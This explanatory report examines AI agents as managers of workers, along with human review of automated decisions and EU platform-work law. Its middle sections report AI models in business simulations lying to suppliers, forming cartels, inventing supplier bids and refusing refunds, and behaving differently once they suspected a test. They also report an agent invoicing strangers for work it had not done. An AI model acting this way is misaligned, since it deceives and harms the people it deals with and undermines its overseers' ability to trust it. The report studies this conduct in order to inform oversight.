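| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

Raising the reward from 6 to 9 gains four units of speed and loses two of care. If a unit of care is worth more than twice as much to the employer as a unit of speed, the employer is worse off even before paying the larger bonus. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best choice for such jobs, even if the employer can measure one part perfectly.

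The result depends on the two parts competing for effort. Knowing the streets well makes a courier faster and safer, so rewarding speed could also improve safety if it led couriers to learn the streets.

### Adding an AI agent in the middle

When an AI agent manages the workers, the problem can occur twice, first in the goal the agent is given and then in the incentives it sets. Suppose a restaurant owner wants a business that makes money, obeys the law and keeps its staff, but scores the agent only on monthly profit. The agent decides that fast deliveries raise profit, and pays couriers a bonus for each one, however carelessly they ride. Couriers could then get hurt even though nobody wants them to.

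*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that most of today's AI agents have no hidden agenda, unlike the self-interested employees of economic theory. An agent can still do harm if its designers give it an incomplete objective, or if it finds a loophole that raises its score without achieving what they wanted, like a warehouse worker scanning the same book ten times. The second problem is known as reward hacking.

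Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without questioning them. For an AI system, this zone includes almost anything that its safety training does not block. A harmful order could therefore pass from an owner to an agent to a worker without any of them stopping to think about it. The researchers propose building agents that question an ambiguous order or ask a person to check it.

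The economic model doesn't fit AI agents perfectly. People neglect unmeasured work partly because they get tired, but an agent can answer every courier's message and still plan tomorrow's orders. This helps when two aims compete only for the manager's attention, but not when the aims themselves conflict, such as meeting a tight deadline and stopping at red lights.

An agent could also measure work better than a platform does. If couriers began marking orders as delivered before dropping them off, it could ask customers when the food arrived. But it has a reason to fix only the measures that affect its own score. If injuries do not count toward the score, the agent gains nothing by recording them.

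### A deadline that raises the score and injures people

Suppose an agent manages deliveries for a restaurant and can shorten the deadline from 40 minutes to 30. Faster deliveries add $80 a day in profit. They also add a 1 in 250 chance each day of an injury that costs $30,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, or $120 a day on average. The couriers are contractors and pay these costs themselves.

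| Effect per day | Agent's score | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | +$80 | +$80 |
| Expected injury costs | Not counted | −$120 |
| Total | +$80 | −$40 |

The agent shortens the deadline because doing so raises its score, even though the change costs more than it brings in. Experience may not correct the mistake, because 89 percent of 30-day months would pass without an extra injury. The agent would have a reason to keep the longer deadline only if the owner included more than two thirds of the injury costs in the score.

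A dispatch program with a fixed 40-minute deadline would keep that deadline until a person changed it. Its designers can choose a dangerous deadline, as China's platforms did, but the program trades safety for speed only where they wrote that in. An agent whose goal is profit can also consider other ways to raise it, such as shorter breaks, heavier loads, deliveries on icy roads and lower pay for waiting.

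Suppose there are 100 possible changes to how a platform manages its workers, and ten of them raise profit by making workers lose more than the platform gains. Designers with time to consider only five of the 100, chosen at random, would find 0.5 harmful changes on average. An agent that tried all 100 would find all ten, and if the owner banned one of them, such as a shorter deadline, the other nine would still be available. The agent would also find more of the changes that help everyone, such as a better route. Platforms that run thousands of A/B tests already search this way, so an agent would differ from them partly in scale.

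This example assumes that the agent is good at finding profitable changes and indifferent to harms that its score doesn't measure. Experiments have tested both assumptions, though mostly in businesses without employees.

### What agents did when told to make money

Andon Labs, which runs the shop and café, also tests AI models in a simulated business called *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. Andon Labs instructs the model to maximize profit and tells it that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

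Some models took such instructions literally. In a version where several models competed, Claude Opus 4.6 saw that a rival was short of stock, reasoned that it could profit from the shortage, and sold the rival KitKats at a 75 percent markup, according to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. It also deceived rivals about suppliers and formed cartels with competitors to keep prices high.

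TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids while reaching a record balance. The table shows that balance alongside later results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each balance is the average of six solo runs. Andon Labs looked for cartels in separate games between models.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
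|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

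The lab counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had access to the true figure or had clearly made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 understated the prices it had been paying by about a fifth when it told a new supplier what its previous distributor had charged. In another run, it asked its supplier for a discount, was refused, and told a competing supplier that it was already getting the discounted prices, which the competing supplier then matched.

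The most successful model never lied, so a high score did not require dishonesty. How an agent behaves when its goal is to make money also depends on its training, which can remove one kind of misconduct while leaving others. Opus 5.5 stopped joining cartels but still lied to suppliers. Similarly, the restaurant's agent could obey a ban on short deadlines and cut breaks instead.

OpenAI has also reported a large improvement on a different test, which checks whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as Astra, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. An owner therefore cannot assume that a model will behave well because a related one did.

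### Did the models know it was a test?

The models often realized that they were in a simulation, which makes their behavior harder to interpret. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. It also called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement it could pass off as "market stabilization". In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance.

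Opus 4.8 behaved better. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that it declined to collude because doing so was risky and "probably against the rules", apparently not because it thought collusion was wrong. A model restrained by fear of a penalty may behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking.

Claude Fable 5.2 also became suspicious, and recalled a paper about the test. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and a customer's complaint was a test question, and was partly right, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices and came 12th. A model that suspects a test may therefore be more careful or more ruthless than it would be in a real shop.

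Agents are also still far from finding every profitable trade. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the table, made about a quarter of that.

### Two trials with real money

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which real people received the agents' messages. The lab gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible.

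One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then switched to the payment company Stripe and invoiced strangers for a total of $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. The lab voided all the invoices, and none of the seven businesses earned any revenue. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

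These agents burdened strangers, but they weren't relentless or effective. Agents have also done poorly so far in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which they invent businesses and try to make a profit. One agent's business, which prints funeral programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

None of these experiments gave the agents employees, so any claim about how they would treat workers is an inference. It is a reasonable inference for costs that affect the agent's balance in the same way. An agent that keeps a customer's refund to raise its balance has the same reason to keep a courier's waiting pay. But developers may train models to treat employees more carefully than suppliers, with whom people expect some hard bargaining.

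### How models weigh workers' enjoyment

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (November 2026) looked more directly at how models treat workers. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, they asked 800 people in the United States and 21 language models to play a manager choosing between a human worker and an AI system for each project. The manager knew how accurate each would be, and how much more or less the human would enjoy the project than their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

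The first 200 participants gave up some accuracy to make the work more enjoyable. On average, 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, they would typically give the project to the human only when the human's enjoyment was at least 35. They also gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project than to giving someone a pleasant one.

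Enjoyment also affected most of the models' choices, but to widely varying degrees. Eight of the 21 models gave it significantly less weight than people did. The most extreme model gave one point of accuracy as much weight as about 25 points of enjoyment. The smallest difference in accuracy was five points, so even the maximum enjoyment of 100 could not have changed this model's choice.

The other 600 participants saw projects with low, medium or high stakes. Collins and colleagues found that people needed 3.0 points of enjoyment to give up one point of accuracy when the stakes were low, and 6.1 when they were high. The models' choices changed much more with the stakes. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, but at high stakes, 19 gave it less. Five models never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment when the stakes were high.

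These results suggest that a language model doesn't automatically ignore everything except output, but that a few words in its instructions could make a big difference. An owner who describes every order as critical might, without asking for it, get an agent that almost entirely ignores how workers feel.

The study included many people and 40 answers from each model for every project, so it is strong evidence about hypothetical choices but weaker evidence about real management. The participants were not necessarily managers, each project involved a different worker, and nobody could quit. The models also got a number for each worker's enjoyment, which an agent in a real workplace would have to find out. The study measured enjoyment, not injuries or pay, and did not reward the models for accuracy. The same models might make harsher choices if an owner scored them on profit.

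### How workers might resist an agent

Nobody has yet studied how workers resist an AI manager over months. The predictions in the table are inferences from events observed in other settings or in very few workplaces.

| Inferred | Observed |
|---|---|
| Workers will argue for exceptions | Wall Street Journal staff talked a vending agent into giving away nearly all its stock, according to Blockworks |
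| Workers will take advantage of what the agent forgets | Luna formally recorded only 6 of a worker's 17 late arrivals, but no account suggests that the worker planned this |
| Workers will appeal to the agent's values | Opus 5.5 rejected price collusion about 30 times |
| The agent will respond to tricks within hours | Qwen changed its approach during a 72-hour test after email providers blocked it |
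| The agent will bargain with each worker separately | Vending agents quoted invented prices to individual suppliers |

Any gig courier who learns how to trigger a higher fee can do it, but arguing with an agent for an exception works only for people who argue well. A worker who writes fluently might get Sunday off, while a quieter colleague has to cover the shift. Owners can make an agent harder to persuade. Andon Labs put an AI chief executive in charge of the vending agent in Anthropic's office, with targets such as making no sales at a loss. The agent gave away less after that, although Blockworks notes that customers may have grown tired of asking.

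Relying on an agent's forgetfulness is risky because the records may still exist. Luna recommended dismissal after the lab had it review the worker's whole history. An Uber driver can see their acceptance rate falling, but a worker whose agent has lost track of a rule may be confronted with months of violations at once.

Workers could also point out harms that the agent's score leaves out. A courier might write that nobody can meet the new deadline without running red lights. A fee formula cannot respond to that message, but an agent might extend the deadline. But Fable 5's behavior shows that a model can recognize something as wrong and still do it. For a model like Opus 4.8, a warning that the owner could be fined might work better than an appeal to sympathy. The task-assignment study suggests that saying a job is unpleasant would help most when little depends on the job.

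Workers could game this in another way. If the agent gave better shifts to people who said they hated the bad ones, everyone would have a reason to say that, and the agent might stop believing any of them. Fable 5.2 suspected that a customer's complaint was part of a test. That was a fair guess in a simulation, but a manager with the same habit in an actual workplace could treat a report of a real injury as a trick.

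Agents may also close loopholes faster than platforms do, perhaps within hours. Qwen's switch to invoices shows that an agent can change tactics quickly after hitting an obstacle, but not that it can recognize when its own workers are tricking it. Frequent changes would make the rules harder for honest workers to follow.

### Bargaining with one worker at a time

Separate bargaining could do the most damage to collective action. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, fares rise by $6 for everyone if at least 40 log off. Each driver who logs off loses $3 in work, so each of the 40 comes out $3 ahead.

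An agent could privately offer one of the 40 drivers $4 to come back. The driver would accept, because $4 is more than the $3 gain from staying off. With only 39 drivers still logged off, fares would not rise, and each of the 39 would lose $3. The owner would pay $4 and avoid $600 in higher fares. If 50 drivers had logged off as a precaution, the agent would need to win back 11 of them, for $44 in total.

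A platform could make the same offers, but an agent could also write to each driver, answer objections and find out who most needs the money. It might also claim that other drivers had already agreed to return. Opus 5.5 got a lower price by telling a supplier about an offer that did not exist. A driver alone at home would find a claim about other drivers just as hard to check.

Once drivers know that the agent pays people to come back, more of them will log off to collect the $4. The agent therefore has to keep the tactic secret, which is difficult among drivers who wait at the same airport every night but would be easier among strangers who do single errands.

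Agents that manage workers for different owners might cooperate, too. If vending agents can agree by email not to undercut each other's prices, hiring agents could agree not to raise wages. This is also an inference, and such agreements may not last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

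Workers may have more power in small workplaces. Mona cannot make coffee, so a few baristas could close Andon Café for the day by jointly refusing to work, and they see each other often enough to plan it.

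## Does human review of automated decisions protect workers?

One safeguard against an agent that harms workers to raise its score is to have a person check its decisions. Uber says it already does this before permanently closing a driver's account. But a reviewer can protect a worker only if they have the authority to change the decision, enough time to consider it, the relevant facts and the willingness to disagree with the software. Evidence from courts, appeals and an experiment suggests that reviewers often lack at least one of these.

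### What the Amsterdam court found

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber deactivated four drivers for alleged fraud after software flagged their accounts. Uber said that specialists in Krakow investigated the flags, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. The human review mattered because European data protection law limits when companies can leave such serious decisions entirely to software. In 2021 a lower court accepted Uber's description of the process, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

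In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a suspended driver before making a final decision.

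The court treated the fourth driver differently because Uber had interviewed that driver first. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the interview made it plausible that a person had really been involved in the decision. An interview can also add information, because a driver may know why a trip took a strange route, while a second reviewer reading the same fraud alert adds little.

The court was judging what Uber could prove, so its ruling does not show that the reviewers ignored the evidence or that the drivers were innocent. Uber still says that people made the decisions and that the rulings concern only a few drivers. To show that its reviews are real, a company would need to record what reviewers looked at, whom they spoke to and how often they changed a decision.

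The court also ordered Uber and Ola Cabs to explain further how their software set pay, allocated trips and, in Ola's case, scored drivers for likely fraud. Both companies argued that these were trade secrets, but the court found that withholding everything was disproportionate. Drivers cannot correct a reviewer's mistake if they do not know what the company thinks they did.

Some decisions may have had no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber plans to appeal. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and deactivated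 only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

### How often appeals succeed

If reviewers caught most mistakes before closing an account, few appeals should succeed. Published success rates range from almost none to almost all.

The Columbian reports that the Seattle study of deactivations found that about 80 percent of drivers who had help from their union got their accounts back. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) gives two conflicting figures for New York City, one from a survey by the New York Taxi Workers Alliance and the other from the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds and which helps drivers appeal.

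| Who the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|
| Seattle drivers with help from the union | About 80% reinstated |
| 154 deactivated Uber drivers in New York who said they had appealed | 95% still locked out |
| Cases the Independent Drivers Guild opened in New York in one year | 90% reinstated |

Both New York organizations have an interest in the result, because the Alliance is campaigning for a law against unfair deactivations and the Guild opposes it. They also count different people. The survey covered deactivated drivers, so it probably missed many who had already returned to work. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that the Guild's cases include drivers who were late for a vehicle inspection or were missing paperwork, and who can return once they fix the problem. Drivers accused of crimes such as assault cannot use the review panel that the Guild set up with Uber.

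Appeal success rates can differ widely depending on which drivers are counted. Suppose 800 drivers appeal over paperwork and 760 succeed, while 200 appeal against a passenger's accusation and only 40 succeed. The overall success rate is 80 percent, but it is 20 percent for the drivers accused by passengers, who most need someone to weigh the evidence. A survey of only the drivers still locked out would show a success rate of zero.

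Nagaraj Rao (2025) cites a study from Washington State in which platforms overturned 80 percent of deactivations on appeal. If this is the Seattle study, the figure needs qualifying, because these drivers had the union's help. That help takes a lot of work. Nagaraj Rao describes organizers collecting earnings from screenshots, copying them into spreadsheets and arguing over the evidence in arbitration. The union may also have attracted drivers with stronger cases, so its help does not necessarily explain the whole success rate.

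Even a successful appeal can come too late to prevent a large loss of income. Seattle drivers who got their accounts back had waited a median of 111 days. A driver who normally earned $800 a week would have lost about $12,700 in that time. Under rules that took effect in 2025, platforms in Seattle must usually give 14 days' notice and pay workers for the work they missed if a deactivation was unjustified, according to Fair Work Center's *Deactivation resources*. Back pay gives platforms a reason to review cases quickly, because they owe more the longer an unjustified deactivation lasts.

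An outside body can also make a company more willing to reconsider. In Australia, Uber deactivated a driver over an alleged fight with passengers, though the driver said he had been assaulted. Uber reactivated his account after he applied to a tribunal, according to the employment lawyers Motro and Setter. Uber may have wanted to avoid a hearing, so the reactivation does not show who was right about the fight.

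### What managers miss when they check an AI's work

Experiments can measure a reviewer's accuracy more directly, because researchers know which errors they planted. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organization listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass describes one manager's company that had an agent called Kevin, where people asked "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something went wrong.

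Wiles and colleagues then gave managers 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing errors. Finance managers got budgets and the others got job descriptions. The researchers randomly told each manager that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three cases. The analysis covered 813 managers.

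Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to the main results. But it did among managers whose organizations already had AI agents on a chart:

| Measure | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
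| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score rises when managers catch errors and drops when they raise false alarms. It fell by about 16 percent when an AI employee had done the work, but not when a human employee had, so managers did not simply relax because the work came from a subordinate.

Asking for another review was often the right decision. The experiment paid managers who asked after missing more than half the errors, and penalized those who asked after catching most of them. In organizations that list AI agents on their organization chart, managers who thought they were checking an AI employee's work made this choice correctly more often, because they had missed more errors and needed more help. When asking cost nothing, 98 percent of a comparison group asked, compared with 45 percent when it could cost them money. A company that lets managers pass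 decisions along without penalty could therefore overwhelm its second reviewer.

These results call for some caution because the differences appeared in one subgroup, with no overall effect, and that subgroup probably had only about 60 managers for each label. Companies also chose whether to put agents on a chart, though the researchers found that managers' use of AI, their industry and the size of their company did not explain the pattern. Managers might also check a dismissal more carefully than a budget.

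Managers who thought the drafts came from an AI tool caught only 41 percent of the errors on average, a finding that does not depend on the subgroup. Two independent reviewers this accurate would catch about 65 percent between them, and three would catch 79 percent. In practice they would do worse, because people tend to miss the same difficult errors. The managers had about four minutes per document, and someone reviewing a long queue of deactivations may have no more time than that.

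### Why an agent is harder to review

If a platform's software follows a fixed rule, such as closing every account with a rating below 4.6, an auditor can test the rule once and know how it will apply to the next driver, at least until an engineer changes it. An AI agent may judge each case anew in a conversation, so seeing it treat one worker fairly gives the auditor less evidence of how it will treat another.

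There can also be too many decisions for a reviewer to check. Suppose an agent makes 60 decisions a day about staff, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes three hours. Checking a random tenth takes 18 minutes, but if one decision that day was seriously unfair, the reviewer has a nine in ten chance of missing it.

A reviewer can see some harms, such as one worker getting nearly every Sunday shift, only by looking at many decisions together. Similarly, the Amsterdam court judged the effect of Uber's dynamic pricing as a whole, describing the fares as "successive decisions" that together determine a driver's income. A shop owner could likewise review each worker's hours, pay, Sunday shifts and warnings every month, which would take less time than reading every message.

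The reviewer also needs facts that do not come from the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that people should verify an agent's work with evidence from outside the model's account. In a dispute about lateness, that evidence might be the shop's alarm records and a conversation with the employee. More facts do not always help the worker, though. At Andon Market, Luna recommended dismissal only after someone at the lab reminded it of earlier warnings.

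It is unclear how many agents one person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues say the number depends on the task, and that organizations need to find out how many a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Until they do, an owner who puts one employee in charge of 50 agents won't know whether that is too many.

### Logs, limits and approvals

Owners can reduce their review work by limiting what an agent may do alone. The table gives invented costs for a shop with 20 employees.

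| Control | Owner's time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A log of every decision and the information behind it | An hour a month to read each worker's totals | Nobody reads it |
| A ban on dismissals and on payments over $500 | Almost none until the agent reaches a limit | The agent cuts someone's shifts to zero without dismissing them |
| Human approval for dismissals, pay cuts and formal warnings | 45 minutes for each case | The owner approves everything without looking |

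Reading a log takes more effort than keeping one, so summaries matter. Seattle requires platforms to report total deactivations and reinstatements, along with statistics on how they handle challenges, according to a guide from the city's Office of Labor Standards. An owner could ask for similar totals from an agent's log, as long as ordinary software calculates them and the agent cannot edit them. A detailed log may also reduce workers' privacy by preserving what they told the agent about their health or family.

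Limits work even when the owner is asleep, but they can also block good decisions. An agent with a $500 limit might be unable to pay for an urgent heating repair, leaving staff in a cold shop. Limits also need to cover gradual changes. A rule that alerts the owner when anyone's hours fall by a quarter within a month would catch an agent that was forcing a worker out by gradually cutting their shifts.

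Approval takes the most attention, so it makes sense to reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for such decisions. Suppose a wrongful dismissal costs a worker $6,000, one proposed dismissal in 20 is wrong, and the reviewer catches 41 percent of the wrong ones. Each review then prevents an average of $123 in harm. If a review takes 45 minutes of the owner's time, worth $30, it is worthwhile even though the reviewer misses more than half of the wrongful dismissals. At the same error rates, reviewing a shift change that could cost a worker $40 would prevent an average of only 82 cents in harm.

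But the owner spends the $30 and the worker gets most of the benefit. An owner with two cases a week may still review them properly. With 40 cases a week, proper review would take 30 hours, and the owner would be strongly tempted to just click "approve".

### Workers as overseers

Workers are often the first to notice an agent's mistake, as the baristas were with Mona's egg order. They also see consequences that may never appear in a log, such as a near miss on the road.

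Workers may not speak up. Tomašev and colleagues draw on research in aviation and medicine, where large differences in authority can stop junior staff from voicing concerns. The risk of losing income can have the same effect. If a worker thinks complaining carries a one in ten chance of losing $2,000 of work, the expected cost of complaining is $200. The benefit may go mostly to colleagues or customers, so staying silent is often safer for the worker.

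A named human contact would help workers, as long as messages reach that person without passing through the agent. An agent that reads complaints about itself could answer them persuasively, and the owner might never hear about them. The contact must also have the power to stop an order. Zhu and Cai argue more broadly that people affected by an agent need their own ways to learn about its decisions, contest them and get a remedy.

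Workers also need to know what a task is for, so an agent could state the purpose and the owner's name in every task. Some owners would object that this reveals their plans to competitors. They could tell a marketplace's staff the full purpose and give the worker a more general description, but the worker would then have to trust the marketplace.

Workers must be protected from less visible penalties as well as from dismissal. The painter at Andon Market feared retaliation despite not being an employee Luna could fire. For regular staff, an owner could require human approval for any cut in hours within three months of the worker filing a report. A stranger hired for one errand has no future shifts to protect, so they would need payment for the time already spent and an assurance that refusing would not lower their rating.

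Workers cannot catch every problem, especially when an agent has split a project among strangers. Some of their reports will be mistaken, and some workers may call a task unsafe because they dislike it. Somebody has to investigate these reports, so relying on workers reduces the owner's work but does not remove it. Reporting problems is also extra work for the workers, and the owner should arguably pay them for it.

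### Does a human check give false comfort?

A weak review can be worse than none if people drop other protections because of it. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmful decisions a month and nobody reviews them. The owner then hires a reviewer who stops 41 percent of harmful decisions. If the owner feels safe enough to let the agent make twice as many risky decisions, the harmful ones rise to 40 a month and about 24 get through.

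Review can also weaken a worker's legal position. Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, that the court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A company could therefore owe workers less information if a person makes the final decision, even when the process was mostly automated. A symbolic reviewer would not be enough, because European guidance requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

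These are good reasons to distrust a signature on its own, but they do not show that review is useless. The driver Uber interviewed at least had a chance to answer the accusation, and most Seattle drivers who had a union's help got back to work. Review looks most useful when the worker can respond, someone can help them gather evidence, and the company loses money by delaying.

Some protections don't need a reviewer. Seattle's rules bar platforms from deactivating workers based only on customer ratings, so nobody has to judge whether a particular low rating was fair. An owner could prohibit an agent from scheduling anyone for more than five days in a row and have ordinary scheduling software enforce the limit.

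For decisions that still need judgment, owners can test their reviewers much as Wiles and colleagues tested managers. Each year, owners could add ten invented dismissals with clear mistakes to the queue, such as a warning sent to the wrong employee, and count how many the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who approves nine of the ten does little to protect workers, even if they have signed off on many real cases.

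## Who is legally and morally responsible for an AI agent's orders?

If an AI agent sets a deadline that nobody can meet safely and a courier gets hurt, someone has to pay the medical bills. The agent's owner may never have seen the order, and the agent has no assets. Gig workers have faced a simpler version of this problem, because the companies that controlled their work denied being their employers. The rules that courts and lawmakers made in response would cover some AI agents but not others.

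### How platforms avoided an employer's duties

An employer usually owes its staff a minimum wage, paid leave and sick pay, while a company that hires an independent contractor owes little beyond the agreed price. Uber's British contracts went further and described the company as a booking agent that introduced drivers to passengers. On paper, each driver ran a small business and made a separate contract with every passenger.

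In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this description. It ruled that the drivers were "workers", a category in British law between employees and the self-employed. Workers have a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays, but cannot claim unfair dismissal. The judges relied on five facts about the job:

- Uber set the fares, so drivers could not charge more.
- Uber wrote the contract, and drivers had no say in its terms.
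- Uber monitored how often drivers refused or canceled trips, and logged them off if they did so too often.
- Uber used passengers' ratings to control how drivers worked.
- Uber limited contact between drivers and passengers, so drivers could not build up their own customers.

The court reasoned that Parliament had created these rights for people with little bargaining power. If a contract's wording decided who had these rights, the company that wrote it could easily escape the law.

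The court in this case treated the control over drivers as Uber's, even though software exercised much of it. An owner whose AI agent sets prices and penalizes refusals would therefore struggle to argue that the agent was in charge. A worker who sets their own hourly rate and does one errand would have a weaker case than Uber's drivers, because fewer of the five facts would apply.

A court ruling does not necessarily change how companies behave. Spain's Supreme Court decided in 2020 that couriers for the delivery platform Glovo were employees, and a "Rider Law" followed a year later. EUobserver reports that some companies changed their practices but Glovo, the largest, kept hiring couriers as contractors. Social Europe's *EU Pushes to Reclassify Platform Workers but How Will Platforms React* describes a platform that made cosmetic changes to avoid the law and had not been penalized a year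 later. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes it easier for workers to claim employment rights. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The presumption does not automatically apply in tax, criminal or social security cases, and for contracts that already existed on December 2, 2026, it covers only the period from that date.

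The presumption helps workers who cannot see how the software controls them, because they no longer have to prove the whole case. But national law still decides what counts as direction and control. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell's survey of lawyers at the employment law firm Littler, an Irish lawyer predicts that platforms will often rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a worker does not have to do the work personally.

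The directive's rules on software also protect contractors. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, or on their private conversations
- collect data while someone is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or taking collective action
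- infer characteristics such as health, ethnic origin, religion or migration status
- identify workers by comparing their biometric data with a database.

These bans would be harder for an AI agent to follow than for a dispatch program, because workers can tell the agent how they feel. If a courier writes, "I can't face another shift today," the ban on processing emotional data, read literally, might cover storing that message, even if the courier wanted the agent to take it into account. A platform could have the agent record only that the courier is unavailable.

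Platforms must also give workers written information about their automated systems, including the main factors behind decisions, how much each factor matters, and the grounds for closing an account or refusing payment. Workers must get it by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions. A platform with a fixed formula could comply by describing it, but an agent that weighs each case differently has no fixed list of factors to disclose. An agent that rewrites its rules overnight would break the notice requirement. The platform might have to restrict the agent to published criteria.

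A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Platforms must have enough reviewers with the training and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. Workers can ask for an explanation, talk to a contact person and request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If a decision has violated a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how these decisions affect workers.

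The right to an explanation covers decisions that software has "taken or supported", so a platform cannot avoid explaining a decision by having a person sign it. The Amsterdam rulings on Uber had left that possibility open under data protection law.

### Which countries met the deadline?

Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had completed consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

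Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for a late whistleblower law. But the fines do not go to workers, who generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it.

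Some workers could even lose protection. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labor laws. The directive does not allow governments to use it to justify reducing workers' existing protection.

### Does the directive cover AI agents?

The directive applies to a "digital labour platform", which it defines as a person or company providing a service that is at least partly remote and electronic, responds to a customer's request, depends on organizing paid work by individuals, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. Nobody has yet tested in court how this definition applies to AI agents, so the table is one interpretation of the text.

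| Condition | Marketplace where agents hire people | Café whose agent manages employees | Private person whose agent hires directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly remote and electronic | Yes | No, customers come in | The agent works online, but the person provides no service |
| At a customer's request | Yes, the agent's owner is the customer | Yes | No, the person is the customer |
| Depends on organizing paid work | Probably, if it does more than show listings | Arguable | No, for the same reason |
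| Uses automated monitoring or decisions | Probably | Yes | Yes |
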